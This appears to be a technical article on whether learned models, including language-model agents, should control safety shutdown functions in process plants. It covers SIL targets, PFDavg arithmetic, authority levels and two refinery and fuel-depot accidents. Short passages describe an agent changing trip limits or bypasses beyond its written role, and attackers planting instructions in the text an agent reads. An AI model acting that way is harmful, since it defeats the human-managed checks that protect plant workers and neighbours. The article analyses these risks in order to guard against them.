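# Giving learned models authority over safety shutdowns in process plants

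## What a safety shutdown system does and what authority a model could hold over it

A safety instrumented system (SIS) is a set of sensors, logic and valves or switches that brings a plant to a safe state when a dangerous condition arises. Refineries, chemical works and gas plants rely on these systems. Engineers keep them separate from the basic process control system (BPCS), which runs the plant in normal operation by constantly making small adjustments. The SIS may go years without acting. When a measurement crosses a limit, it automatically closes a valve or stops a machine, which is called a trip.

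A trip usually follows a simple rule, such as closing a valve when the pressure exceeds a set limit. A learned model, whose behaviour comes from training data rather than rules an engineer wrote, can combine many measurements at once. It might catch trouble earlier than a single limit would, or tell a real emergency from a broken sensor, but it might also be wrong. The consequences of a mistake depend on what the plant's designers have let the model do, since the same mistake can reduce production in one arrangement and rupture a vessel in another.

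### One pressure rise, from normal control to the relief valve

Take a steel vessel in a gas plant. Gas enters through an inlet valve and leaves through an outlet line, and the BPCS holds the pressure near 40 bar by adjusting the outflow. An alarm sounds in the control room at 44 bar, the SIS trips at 47, and a spring-loaded relief valve opens at 50, the vessel's design pressure. Assume that a flange starts to leak at 60. (These are illustrative figures for an ordinary arrangement.)

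The outlet blocks, and the pressure climbs by 2 bar a minute. The BPCS opens its control valve fully, but this has no effect. After two minutes the alarm sounds. The operator then has ninety seconds to find the cause and respond before the pressure reaches 47 bar.

At that point the SIS acts. *Safety Instrumented Systems*, a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (Lundteigen, 2026), divides such a system into input elements, a logic solver and final elements. On this vessel the input element is a pressure transmitter that serves only the safety system. The logic solver is a safety controller, which compares the transmitter's signal with the 47-bar limit. The final element is a shutdown valve on the inlet. When the pressure exceeds the limit, the controller cuts the current to a small solenoid valve, which vents the air holding the shutdown valve open, and a spring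 closes the shutdown valve. The whole chain is one safety instrumented function (SIF), or one task of the system. An SIS usually runs many SIFs on a shared controller, which engineers accept because the emergencies they respond to seldom coincide.

The blocked outlet is a demand, a real event that requires the safety function to act. On most process plants, demands on a given function occur no more than once a year. A missed trip is when the valve stays open during a demand, and a spurious trip is when it closes without one, perhaps because the transmitter has failed.

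If the trip is missed, the pressure reaches 50 bar five minutes after the blockage, and the relief valve opens and sends gas to the flare, the stack where the plant burns off gas it has to release. The relief valve is purely mechanical, so it is not a SIF even though it performs a safety function. If it also sticks shut, the flange leaks ten minutes after the blockage. The process safety time is the time from the start of the deviation to the harmful event if nothing acts, which here is ten minutes. The trip's detection, logic and valve travel must together take less time than that, with a margin.

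Engineers call these successive defences layers of protection. A plant's risk assessment counts the risk reduction from only some of them, which are called credited. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, takes one failure in ten as typical for an operator who must act on demand in a well-designed system. With only ninety seconds available, an assessor might well give this alarm no credit. Lundteigen also notes that operators see and act largely through the BPCS, so one BPCS fault can weaken both layers. Shutdown systems commonly send a close command to the BPCS as well as to their own valve. The command to the BPCS is useful, but the assessment doesn't credit it.

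The credit for a SIF depends on its average probability of failure on demand (PFDavg), the chance that it fails to act when needed. Safety integrity levels (SILs) sort these probabilities into four bands. For rarely used functions, SIL 1 covers a PFDavg from 0.01 to 0.1, and each higher level is ten times stricter. According to Lundteigen, SIL 1 and 2 are often enough in process plants because several protection layers together reduce the risk.

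Systematic failures come from faults in specification, design or procedure rather than from wear, such as a level transmitter with too short a range or a calibration that a technician did incorrectly. All software faults are systematic, and so are the errors that training leaves in a learned model. Adding a second identical copy of the model offers little protection against these errors, because both copies will tend to be wrong in the same situations.

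### The safe state, and plants where stopping is dangerous

The vessel is in its safe state when the inlet is shut and no more gas can enter. The system is designed to move the equipment towards that state whenever something breaks. The controller has to keep current flowing to hold the valve open, so a power cut or a severed cable closes it, and a loss of air pressure does too. Engineers call this design de-energise-to-trip. A transmitter can follow the same principle by forcing its signal outside the valid range when it detects an internal fault. This approach causes more spurious trips, which Lundteigen treats as a consequence of putting safety before production.

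Anyone who adds a model to this circuit has to decide what happens when the model's computer crashes. The valve could close, in keeping with the principle, or the conventional trip could keep working without the model. Either may be right, depending on the model's authority. A crash that holds the valve open is not acceptable on this vessel, whatever authority the model has.

Shutting down is not always safe. Some chemical processes have to run until a reaction is complete, because stopping early can lead to a runaway. Others need an action that takes power, such as injecting an inhibitor or supplying emergency cooling, and HSE warns that this kind of protection depends heavily on its supplies of electricity, air or water. On such plants a spurious trip can itself start an accident, so "if in doubt, trip" is not a safe rule for a model or any other system.

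### Process shutdown, emergency shutdown, and fire and gas systems

The vessel's trip belongs to the process shutdown system, which protects individual items of equipment. It closes valves and stops machines locally, and it leaves the electrical supply on. If the flange did leak, two wider systems would respond. The fire and gas system has detectors around the plant. After a confirmed leak or fire, it can start fire pumps and close ventilation dampers, and it passes the confirmation to the emergency shutdown system. The emergency shutdown system works across the whole site, isolating sections of the plant and shutting down the main power so that live equipment is less likely to ignite the gas.

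On offshore platforms, emergency shutdown has several levels, and each level triggers the ones below it, down to process shutdown. A model connected near the top can therefore stop everything below it. A spurious blackout of the site is much more serious than a spurious closure of the vessel's inlet.

People can also start an emergency shutdown by hand. *§ 33 Emergency shut-down system*, a rule from Norway's petroleum regulator, Havtil, requires manual controls that still work after a fault in the programmable parts. Havtil's guidance adds that these controls must be physically different from those parts. No learned model, whatever its authority, should be able to interfere with a manual shutdown.

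### Why the safety system stands apart from normal control

The BPCS may itself cause the accident, for example when a control valve sticks or a controller freezes and the pressure rises. HSE therefore counts a control system failure as an event that starts an accident, and does not count the system as a protection against that accident. It also does not accept claims that such a system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about eleven years. If one computer handled both control and trip, a single fault could raise the pressure and disable the trip.

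The 61508 Association (2023), an industry group for functional safety, adds that a separate safety system is easier to validate, that revisions to the BPCS cannot disturb it, and that engineers have less to analyse. Separation applies to the sensors, valves and wiring as well as the controller. In practice it can be partial. For example, process shutdown and emergency shutdown sometimes share a valve, but each has its own solenoid valve. Havtil's *§ 34 Process safety system* requires two independent levels of equipment protection. For overpressure, Havtil expects one of them normally to be a relief valve.

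A learned model makes this separation harder to maintain because its advantage comes from combining many measurements, most of which are in the BPCS. A model that reads from the BPCS and sends commands to the SIS connects two systems that engineers deliberately kept apart, so a bad reading or an intruder in the BPCS can now affect the shutdown valve. A model that only reads data is much easier to defend. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, by CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cyber-security agencies, recommends pushing data out of the control network to the model without granting lasting access back in.

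### Six kinds of authority

Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig (2024), in *AI and Functional safety*, borrow a scale from the European aviation regulator that runs from AI that assists people, through AI that collaborates with them, to AI that operates autonomously. The scale measures human involvement, which matters, but it doesn't show whether a model can only cause a trip or can also prevent one. That distinction is important for a shutdown because an autonomous model that can only cause trips may be safer than a supervised one that can prevent them.

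A model has the least authority when it only advises, showing its output on a screen and leaving the decision to the operator. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes an advisory system that is independent of the safety function, so faults in its monitoring do not affect the plant's protection. It also cites a scale of uses from A1, where AI makes automated decisions inside a safety system, to D, where AI has no part in the safety function and cannot affect it. Advice belongs at D only while that separation holds. False warnings waste the operator's attention, but false reassurance is worse, because an operator who is told that a high pressure reading is only a sensor fault may bypass the trip. The advice then has the same effect as a veto.

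A model could also start a trip in addition to the conventional one. Either the model or the 47-bar limit could then close the valve, an arrangement engineers write as 1oo2 (one out of two). On the vessel, this might mean adding a second solenoid valve. If the model misses a demand, the plant is no worse off than before, because the conventional trip still acts at 47 bar. The main concern is spurious trips, which mostly just cost money on this vessel but are hazardous in a reactor that must not stop halfway. The plant keeps its original protection only as long as nobody relaxes the conventional trip. If the plant later tests that trip less often because the model usually acts first, people will be depending on the model for protection without anyone having assessed it.

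Authority to withhold a trip has the opposite effect. The valve closes only when both the limit and the model signal a trip (2oo2), which reduces spurious trips but adds a way to miss a real one. The function now fails if the hardware fails or if the model wrongly blocks a valid trip, so its probability of failure is roughly the sum of the two. An assessor should worry most about a real overpressure that resembles the sensor faults in the training data. Authority to delay a trip is authority to withhold it for a limited time. On the vessel, a ninety-second delay is enough to lift the relief valve, and it uses up part of the six and a half minutes that remain of the process safety time. A designer can at least enforce the limit on a delay with a hard timer outside the model, which is not possible with an open-ended veto.

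If the model is the only decider, it replaces the comparison with 47 bar. Either kind of error then directly affects the valve, and no second logic backs up a missed trip. There seems to be little reason to do this for a pressure vessel, where a fixed limit is enough. The case is stronger for hazards that no simple measurement captures. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework* mentions image segmentation, which means picking out objects in a camera image, as a task where a conventional controller may not handle the data reliably. That also makes a conventional fallback hard to build.

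Authority to change limits or bypasses is probably the most dangerous of the six, although it looks clerical. Plants need bypasses for jobs such as testing a transmitter, when operators inhibit the output of its SIF so that the test does not stop production. Somebody has to lift the inhibit afterwards. If a model leaves it in place, or raises the vessel's limit from 47 to 52 bar, above the relief valve's set pressure, the SIF will not trip when it should, and the fault may stay hidden until the next demand, perhaps a year away. A limit that is too low, by contrast, causes spurious trips, which people notice at once. A model that could grant its own bypasses would undercut Havtil's *Technical and operational regulations*, which require plants to decide in advance how they will compensate for a bypassed safety system, and HSE's expectation that plants have procedures for authorising, recording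 and reviewing overrides.

The remaining functions are reset and restart. HSE advises against trips that reset themselves without adequate justification. In the vessel example, reopening the inlet while the outlet is still blocked sends the pressure straight back up and places a new demand on the trip. Refusing a safe restart only loses production. The wording of a restart command does little to show whether it is safe because, as *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) points out, the same command can be safe or unsafe depending on the state of the machine, which a language model may never receive.

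### Three kinds of learned model

A small frozen classifier, whose parameters stay fixed after training, is the most tractable candidate. For the vessel, it might take in the pressure, its rate of rise, the inlet flow and the position of the outlet valve, and return either "demand" or "no demand". In an ordinary implementation, the same inputs give the same answer every time, so the version that engineers test is the version that runs. The classifier does not need exotic hardware, and CISA and ASD's ACSC note that some modern industrial controllers already run lightweight pre-trained models. However, a new feedstock or a replacement transmitter can move the inputs away from the training data, a change known as data drift, and accuracy may fall even though the parameters have not changed.

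A model that keeps learning in service adjusts its parameters from plant data. This could counter drift, but it also invalidates earlier test evidence because the model has changed since it was tested. Since demands are rare, nearly all the new data come from uneventful operation, and a year without a demand could push the model towards never tripping. HSE's guidance, though old, already treats learning systems in direct process control as novel and in need of an adequate risk assessment. Myklebust and colleagues propose a more manageable approach, in which engineers retrain and re-verify the model offline and a human supervisor controls the update. The result is a series of frozen models, each of which needs its own evidence.

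A language-model agent is a large language model connected to tools that let it read plant data or issue commands. It could read the alarm log, shift notes and operating procedure, and work out that the outlet has blocked from clues that a four-input classifier doesn't receive. But a tester can't list all its possible inputs, and developers usually build in some randomness, so identical inputs can produce different outputs. An attacker may also plant instructions in the text it reads. CISA and ASD's ACSC conclude that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control. They base this warning on the models' general unreliability and tendency to fabricate plausible answers, and cite no trials on shutdown functions.

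An agent's tools and permissions determine its authority. Its designers may intend it only to advise, but if its login also gives it access to the engineering workstation where technicians set trip limits, it can change the 47-bar limit regardless of its written instructions. An assessor should read the list of tools and permissions before reading the prompt.

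## Specifying the shutdown function and its reliability target

Before anyone can judge whether a learned model is good enough to control a trip, the plant has to specify what the trip must do and how often it may fail. IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries, sets out a safety lifecycle for this. It starts with a hazard study and a layer of protection analysis, which together produce a reliability target. A safety requirements specification then records the target and everything the function must do. Design, validation and regular proof testing follow.

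IEC (2016) sets out the requirements in Part 1 of the second edition of IEC 61511, which CENELEC's *EN 61511-1:2017* (2017) adopts unchanged for Europe. Plant owners and their engineering contractors work to this standard, while manufacturers of safety controllers and transmitters mostly work to IEC 61508, the general standard from which IEC 61511 derives.

### The hazard study

Clause 8 calls for a hazard and risk assessment. Most process plants carry out a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which designers, operators and maintenance staff go through the plant drawings one section at a time. They pair a quantity such as flow or pressure with a guideword such as "no", "more" or "reverse", and ask what might cause that deviation and what could result. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, gives the example of a separator vessel. For "more pressure", the team identifies an outlet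 control valve that closes by mistake, which could cause an overpressure and then an explosion. The team scores both frequency and severity at five out of five and refers the case for further analysis.

On the gas plant's vessel, the same guideword leads the team to the blocked outlet. The list of causes is also the list of situations in which a learned model must act, so if the team overlooks a cause, probably nobody will put it in the model's test data either. The 47-bar limit doesn't have this weakness, since it works whatever raised the pressure.

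The team also needs a frequency for each cause. For BPCS faults, clause 8.2.2 rules out any figure below one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, or 0.088 a year, and HSE applies the same limit. The 0.1 a year assumed here for the blocked outlet is therefore allowable even if a BPCS fault causes the blockage. Kenexis, a process-safety consultancy, considers the sentence setting this limit probably the most argued-over in the standard. A plant that claims a frequency below the limit is in effect treating its control loop as a SIL 1 safety function and must manage it as one.

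Clause 8.2.4, added in 2016, requires a security risk assessment that covers deliberate attacks. The assessment should include a model's link to the control network.

### From frequencies to a target

In layer of protection analysis (LOPA), the team multiplies the frequency of the initiating event by the probability that each protection layer fails. The result is the frequency of the harmful event, which the team compares with the plant's tolerable frequency. Kenexis' *When all you eggs are BPCS and SIS protection layers* points out that the standard does not require LOPA. IEC (2016) illustrates several methods in Part 3, including event trees and a safety layer matrix.

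For the vessel, the team estimates that the outlet blocks 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years. It assumes that the operator fails to respond to the alarm one time in ten. The plant tolerates a flange leak at most 0.00005 times a year, or once in 20,000 years. The trip therefore has to satisfy

0.1 × 0.1 × PFDavg ≤ 0.00005

which gives a PFDavg of at most 0.005. This falls in the SIL 2 band, from 0.001 to 0.01. The specification should state both the band and the number, since a trip with a PFDavg of 0.009 would also be SIL 2 but would allow almost twice the tolerable frequency of leaks.

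PFDavg is the right measure because the trip works in low-demand mode. Primatech's *Changes in the second edition of IEC 61511* gives the upper limit for that mode as one demand a year. If the operator catches nine blockages in ten, this trip should be needed about once a century.

A company or regulator has to judge what frequency is tolerable. According to Lundteigen, the offshore industry often accepts the loss of a main safety function, such as the escape routes or the control room, once in 10,000 years. For a single hazardous event, the criterion is often the same or ten times stricter, and the vessel's figure lies in that range. Where the law requires risk to be as low as reasonably practicable, a plant that meets the figure must still add further measures unless their cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A model that can only cause extra trips might be one such measure,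 even if the plant takes no credit for it in the LOPA.

If an assessor refused the alarm credit because ninety seconds is too short, the trip would need a PFDavg of 0.0005, which is SIL 3. But the calculation gives the relief valve no credit, while Lundteigen allows a relief valve a risk reduction of ten in a similar example. Counting the relief valve at 0.1 in place of the alarm would bring the required PFDavg back to 0.005. The target therefore holds if the plant can defend at least one of the two credits.

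A real LOPA also adds up the frequencies of all the causes that lead to the same harm. In one of Lundteigen's examples, the causes together gave an overpressure once in 833 years, when the tolerable frequency was once in 10,000 years. Adding a safety function with a PFDavg of 0.05 reduced the frequency to once in 16,667 years. If the vessel had a second cause as frequent as the blocked outlet, with the same alarm credit, its trip would need a PFDavg of 0.0025.

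### Independence and the limit on BPCS credit

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the layers are independent of one another and of the initiating event, as Jahanian (2025) explains in *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions*. Where they are not, he recommends fault tree analysis, which can represent a shared cause explicitly.

The error can be large. Suppose that half of the blockages come from a BPCS fault that also silences the alarm. Demands on the trip then rise from 0.01 to 0.055 a year, and a trip that just meets its target of 0.005 would allow 0.000275 leaks a year, five and a half times the tolerable frequency. The alarm credit on this vessel therefore depends on a sensor and a display that keep working when the BPCS fails. Likewise, if a learned model reads its inputs from the BPCS, the team cannot multiply in a separate factor for the model in scenarios where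 those inputs may be wrong.

A basic process control system (BPCS) can count as a protection layer, but clause 9.3.2 of IEC 61511 limits the risk reduction that a plant may claim for it to a factor of ten, which corresponds to a failure probability of 0.1. Lundteigen explains the cap by saying that nobody can credibly argue that an ordinary control system is more reliable than the least reliable safety function. Under clause 9.3.3, a plant that wants to claim more than ten has to design and manage the BPCS to IEC 61511.

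Clause 9.3.4 also lets a plant claim at most one BPCS layer in an accident sequence if the BPCS caused the demand, and at most two if it did not. Clause 9.3.5 requires the layers to be independent of the cause of the demand and of each other.

The vessel's trip has to reduce the risk by a factor of 200. Under these clauses, a learned model in an ordinary BPCS can be credited with a factor of ten at most, however well it performs in tests. If the alarm also runs through the BPCS, it takes up one of the permitted layers, so the model might get no credit in scenarios that begin with a control fault.

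Clause 9.2 applies when the instrumented layers together must reduce risk by a factor of 10,000 or more. Kenexis notes that this holds whether the plant relies on one safety system, several, or a mixture that includes BPCS interlocks. The vessel's alarm provides a factor of 10 and its trip a factor of 200, so the total of 2,000 is well below the threshold.

### What the specification must fix

The safety requirements specification turns the LOPA result into instructions that a designer can follow and a tester can check. Clause 10.3 lists nearly thirty items for it to cover, and the plant has to keep it up to date while the system is in use. In Lundteigen's example for a gas detector, the high alarm limit is at most 30% of the lowest concentration at which the gas can burn, and an infrared detector has to respond in less than five seconds.

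A learned model that takes over any part of the trip has to meet the same requirements, and it has to do something extra to meet most of them. The 30-second response time in the table is illustrative.

| Item in the specification | Conventional trip on the vessel | What a learned model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements and trip limit | 47 bar on the safety transmitter | Every input with its valid range, and the output score that counts as a trip |
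| Logic from input to output | Pressure above the limit closes the inlet | The exact version of the model, and the cases it must get right |
| Response time | Inlet shut within 30 seconds of reaching 47 bar | Time to gather data and compute, within the same 30 seconds |
| Safe state | Inlet shut | The output when the model crashes or an input is missing |
| Sources and rate of demand | Blocked outlet, 0.1 a year before the alarm | Causes that the training and test data must cover |
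| Spurious trip rate | A maximum that the plant chooses | The same maximum for model and hardware together |
| Bypasses | Conditions for use, and how staff clear them | Whether the model can see or affect a bypass |
| Operating modes | Start-up, normal running, maintenance | Modes for which there are no data, and what protects the vessel then |
| Proof test | Once a year, with full valve closure | A test that includes the model and its data connections |

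The response time requirement can rule out a model that is accurate but slow. If the pressure is rising at 2 bar a minute, a 30-second response lets it rise by 1 bar, so it stops near 48 bar and the relief valve stays shut. A model that waits for another full minute of readings before deciding fails the requirement. The entry on operating modes also needs care, because a plant may have years of data from normal running but only a few hours from start-up, when pressures and flows behave quite differently.

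The specification limits spurious trips separately because PFDavg covers only missed trips, so even a valve that was always shut would have a PFDavg of zero.

### Calculating PFDavg for one channel

The designer has to show that the proposed hardware meets the target. Some dangerous faults show up during normal operation, for example when a transmitter's self-test detects a broken circuit. A dangerous undetected fault stays hidden until somebody tests the device or a demand exposes it. A shutdown valve that has rusted open is a typical case, because nothing looks wrong while the valve is supposed to be open.

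Let λ be the rate of dangerous undetected failures per hour, and τ the number of hours between proof tests. Just after a successful test, the chance that the device has a hidden fault is zero. It then rises almost in a straight line, and reaches about λτ just before the next test. The average over the interval is half of that:

PFDavg = λτ / 2

Lundteigen (2026), in *Reliability and Safety Analysis*, derives this from a constant failure rate, for which the exact probability of failure by time t is 1 − e^(−λt). The straight line λt is a good approximation while λτ is well below 0.1, and the largest value of λτ on the vessel is 0.007.

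A SIF needs its transmitter, its logic and its valve all to work. Their PFDavg values add up, as long as each is small. With yearly tests, τ is 8,760 hours, and the vessel's loop comes to:

| Part | λ per hour | PFDavg |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure transmitter | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.00131 |
| Safety controller | (value given directly) | 0.0001 |
| Shutdown valve with its solenoid | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.00350 |
| Whole loop | | 0.0049 |

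The loop meets the target of 0.005 by a margin of less than 0.0001. If a model could veto the trip, its chance of wrongly blocking a real demand would have to stay within that margin, which allows roughly one error in 12,000 demands.

The valve accounts for about 70% of this loop's PFDavg, so better sensing or logic can reduce the total by less than a third. Using a model might be justified if it recognises a hazard earlier or prevents spurious trips, but it cannot compensate for a valve that sticks.

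Such a narrow margin also makes the result sensitive to the failure rates. Lundteigen's example uses higher rates of 10⁻⁶ an hour for a sensor, 10⁻⁷ for the logic and 3 × 10⁻⁶ for a valve. With those rates, a single-channel loop comes to 0.018, which is only SIL 1. An assessor should check the source of the rates before the arithmetic.

The simple formula also leaves out the hours when a device is under repair after a detected fault. In one of Lundteigen's comparisons, including those hours raised the PFDavg of a single device from 0.00438 to 0.00447, or about 2%. She calls the difference minor, and for most loops it is, but the same percentage increase would take the vessel's loop just past 0.005.

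### Voting and common causes

Designers can reduce PFDavg by adding channels. A KooN group trips when at least K of its N channels signal a trip. A 1oo2 pair of transmitters therefore misses a demand only if both have failed. The chance of this at time t is (λt)², and its average over the test interval is (λτ)²/3. With 2oo3 voting, two failed channels disable the group. Any of three pairs can fail, so the average is three times as large, (λτ)².

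These formulas assume that the channels fail independently. In reality, the same technician may calibrate both transmitters wrongly, or the same hydrate plug may block both sensing lines. The usual correction assigns a fraction β of the failure rate to common causes and treats these as a single device that all the channels share:

1oo2: PFDavg = ((1 − β)λτ)² / 3 + βλτ / 2

2oo3: PFDavg = ((1 − β)λτ)² + βλτ / 2

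Lundteigen gives 1% to 10% as typical values of β for dangerous undetected failures. With β at 5%, the vessel's transmitters would have a PFDavg of 0.000068 with 1oo2 voting and 0.000072 with 2oo3, compared with 0.00131 for one transmitter. The two arrangements protect the vessel almost equally well, but with 2oo3, a single transmitter that reads high by mistake won't cause a shutdown. The PDS method, common in Norway, doubles the common-cause term for 2oo3 because a shared fault in only two of the three transmitters is enough to disable the arrangement. That would raise the PFDavg for 2oo3 to about 0.00014, which is still small compared with the valve's.

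| Design of the vessel's loop, β = 5% | PFDavg of the loop |
|---|---|
| One transmitter, one valve | 0.0049 |
| Three transmitters (2oo3), one valve | 0.0037 |
| One transmitter, two valves in series (1oo2) | 0.0016 |

As identical devices are added, the common-cause term soon dominates PFDavg. Lundteigen compares several arrangements of a device with λ at 10⁻⁶ an hour, yearly tests and β at 5%. For 1oo2 voting, including common causes raises PFDavg from 0.000026 to 0.00024. Adding a third and fourth identical device, with 1oo4 voting, lowers it only to 0.00022.

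If two identical copies of a learned model read the same inputs, β would be close to 1, and the 1oo2 formula would give nearly the same result as for a single channel. A second channel adds much more protection if it works on a different principle from the model, such as a fixed pressure limit with its own transmitter.

### Hardware fault tolerance

The standards require a minimum hardware fault tolerance as well as a low PFDavg, because a designer can reach a low PFDavg on paper by assuming optimistic failure rates. Hardware fault tolerance is the number of dangerous faults a subsystem can suffer and still work. For KooN voting it is N − K, so it is zero for a single device or 2oo2, one for 1oo2 or 2oo3, and two for 1oo3. Lundteigen compares the rule to brake pads because it limits how much engineers can rely on their calculations.

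Clause 11.4 of IEC 61511 requires no fault tolerance for SIL 1, or for SIL 2 in low-demand mode. It requires a fault tolerance of one for SIL 3 and two for SIL 4. The vessel's single transmitter and single valve are therefore acceptable at SIL 2. If the assessor refused credit for both the alarm and the relief valve, the trip would have to meet SIL 3 and the plant would have to duplicate both devices.

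IEC 61508 gives manufacturers two routes. Route 2H sets the same minimums but requires failure rates from extensive field experience. Exida, a certification company that Lundteigen cites, suggests 30 million operating hours across at least ten applications. A thousand devices would take 3.4 years to accumulate that, and a software upgrade can invalidate the record. Under Route 1H, the minimums depend on the device's complexity and on the share of its failures that are safe or detected. In Lundteigen's example of a SIL 2 pressure trip, Route 1H requires two transmitters and Route 2H only one.

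Route 1H treats a device as simple only if engineers know all its failure modes and can predict its behaviour when it fails. A computer running a learned model is unlikely to qualify. Route 1H does not allow a complex device to be used without redundancy at any SIL if less than 60% of its failures are safe or detected.

### What the number leaves out

PFDavg covers random failures of hardware that worked when new, but it covers almost no systematic failures. If an engineer specifies a trip limit of 52 bar by mistake, the loop's calculated PFDavg is still 0.0049, even though the trip will fail to act at 47 bar on every demand.

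Nobody can derive a reliable failure rate for such mistakes, so the standards control how people do the work. Manufacturers give each device a systematic capability from 1 to 4, which indicates how confident users can be, based on how the device was developed, that systematic faults will not undermine a function of the corresponding SIL. A device for the vessel's SIL 2 trip would normally need a capability of at least 2. The rating holds only if the plant configures and uses the device as its safety manual requires.

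The methods become stricter as the SIL rises. In the IEC 61508 tables that Lundteigen reproduces, project management and step-by-step documentation are mandatory at every level, but the required rigour rises from low at SIL 1 and 2 to high at SIL 4. For software, the tables highly recommend a strongly typed programming language at every level, but systematic checking of error-prone language features only at SIL 3 and 4. "Highly recommended" is close to mandatory, because a developer who omits the method has to explain why.

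Most plants encounter these rules through their supplier's tools. The safety manual for ABB's AC 800M controller permits function block diagrams, which connect tested library blocks on a screen, up to SIL 3. It permits sequential charts only up to SIL 2, and structured text only if the program contains no loops. The engineering software displays a warning for some violations and blocks the program from loading for others.

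The programming language also determines which standard applies. *Perspectives on design and operation of Safety-Instrumented Systems* (Lundteigen, 2019) places application programs written in limited languages, such as function blocks, under IEC 61511, and programs written in general-purpose languages under the more demanding IEC 61508-3. A learned model that runs as C or Python code would fall under IEC 61508-3.

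These methods work well for logic that people write, because a reviewer can compare each line with the specification, but they are much less useful for a learned model. A small neural network is only a fixed series of multiplications and additions, and its code could pass all these checks while its parameters still produced the wrong output for a blocked outlet. Systematic capability for such a model would have to rest on the training data and testing as well as the code, which is where the rules specific to AI apply.

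### Validation and proof testing

Validation under clause 15 checks that the installed trip meets its specification. Engineers raise the pressure signal past 47 bar, time the valve and confirm that the inlet stays shut until somebody resets the function. They also cut the power and disconnect the transmitter to see whether the loop goes to its safe state.

In a functional safety assessment, independent assessors sample the main documents, interview the people responsible and look for anything the project has missed. IEC 61511 describes five stages of assessment. Only the third, just before start-up, is mandatory before the plant runs. The fourth recurs during operation, for example every five years. Lundteigen notes that companies often add the optional early stages because design errors are expensive to correct later. An early assessment seems especially worthwhile for a learned model, since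 it can reveal, before the team spends a year collecting data, that nobody knows how to test a requirement.

The PFDavg calculation remains valid only if proof tests are done at the interval it assumes. If the vessel's owner stretched that interval from one year to two, the loop's PFDavg would rise to 0.0097, still within SIL 2 but almost double the target. The owner also has to record the failures found, recalculate PFDavg from them and shorten the test interval if the devices fail more often than the designer assumed.

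The formula λτ/2 assumes that each test finds every hidden fault. Lundteigen gives 85% to 95% as an example of the share that tests find in practice. A technician can check that a valve closes, for instance, without checking that it seals tightly. Suppose the yearly test finds 90% of the valve's dangerous faults, and the rest stay hidden until an overhaul every ten years. The valve's PFDavg is then

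0.9 × 0.00350 + 0.1 × (8 × 10⁻⁷ × 87,600 / 2) = 0.0067

so the valve alone exceeds the target for the whole loop. Partial-stroke tests, which move the valve about 20% of its travel while production continues, can find some faults earlier, but they do not replace a full closure.

Proof testing does not correct a learned model's errors. When a technician finds a stuck valve and repairs it, the valve's probability of failure drops back to zero, but a frozen model that misreads a certain kind of blockage will still misread it after the test. The model's errors therefore add a fixed probability per demand to PFDavg, and more frequent testing cannot reduce it.

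## Weighing false shutdowns against missed ones

The vessel's target of 0.005 limits how often the trip may miss a demand, but it does not limit false shutdowns. A model that trips on weak evidence will catch nearly every blocked outlet but will also stop production unnecessarily. Requiring stronger evidence reduces these false shutdowns, but eventually the model will wait too long to trip. To choose a setting between these extremes, engineers need to know the consequences of each kind of error and how often it will happen.

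### Two overfillings in 2005

On the night of 10 December 2005, a pipeline was filling a petrol tank at Buncefield, a fuel depot north of London. The tank had a level gauge with three alarms. An independent switch above the alarm levels should have closed the inlet valves automatically. At 03:05 the gauge stuck, so the displayed level stopped rising and none of the alarms could sound. The switch did not work either. Its test lever needed a padlock to hold it in the working position, but the contractors took the padlock for an anti-tamper device and left it off.

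Petrol began to overflow at 05:37, and more than 250,000 litres had escaped when the vapour exploded just after 06:00. The explosion injured over 40 people and started a fire that lasted five days. Nobody died, but the toll might have been worse at any time other than early on a Sunday, according to the Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the official account by the two British regulators that investigated. HSE's *Buncefield response* records that courts convicted five companies and ordered them to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs.

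Nine months earlier, operators at BP's Texas City refinery were restarting a distillation tower 52 metres tall. They pumped in flammable liquid for over three hours without letting any out. The level transmitter covered only part of the bottom 2.7 metres and was not correctly calibrated for the liquid in the tower. Between 11:16 and 13:04 the liquid rose from 20 to 48 metres, while the reading fell from 93% to 78% of the transmitter's range. A separate high-level alarm failed to sound. The liquid overflowed, the relief valves sent it to a stack with no flare, and the vapour ignited. The explosion killed 15 people, injured 180 and caused losses of more than $1.5 billion, according to *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), a report by the CSB, the US agency that investigates chemical accidents.

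Buncefield was a missed trip in the strict sense, but Texas City had no automatic high-level trip because BP relied on the operators to stop the filling. The CSB lists an automatic feed cut-off among the safeguards that could have made the accident less likely.

A learned model that relied on the same level readings would probably have done no better than the operators. But a simple comparison of flow readings would have exposed the problem at Texas City. At one point the control system showed 20,000 barrels a day entering the tower and 4,100 leaving, and even the 4,100 was wrong. Later versions of the Buncefield gauge system could already raise an alarm when the level and the filling data disagreed. The two accidents strongly support independent trips and cross-checking measurements, but they don't show that either needs machine learning.

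### The cost of a needless shutdown

The cost of a false signal depends on how far it spreads. Lundteigen and Rausand (2008), in *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry*, distinguish three events: a spurious operation, in which a single device acts without a demand; a spurious trip, in which the whole safety function acts without a demand; and a spurious shutdown, in which part or all of the process stops. The shutdown accounts for most of the cost.

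An unnecessary shutdown can easily cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to *Avoiding the Dreaded Shutdown* (2018), a brief from the engineering firm Burns & McDonnell. *Spurious trip level (STL) versus SIL*, from the safety consultancy Risknowlogy, gives an example of how a company might grade its trips by cost, with bands from under €100,000 to €50 million per trip. The bands are illustrative, but they suggest how much the cost can vary between plants. For the vessel, we assume $1 million.

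Besides lost production, Lundteigen and Rausand list the stress that stopping and starting puts on equipment as a cost of false shutdowns, but they give no money figure for it. Closing the vessel's inlet may also force the plant upstream to flare gas that has nowhere else to go. A plant would have to estimate the cost of both from its own maintenance and flaring records.

Restarting a plant is itself hazardous. Amoco, which owned the Texas City refinery before BP, analysed 15 years of operations and concluded that incidents were ten times more likely during start-ups than in normal running. The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an industry body, says five times. A later safety digest from the CSB cites a 2010 study in which half of refining incidents happened during start-ups, shutdowns and other infrequent events.

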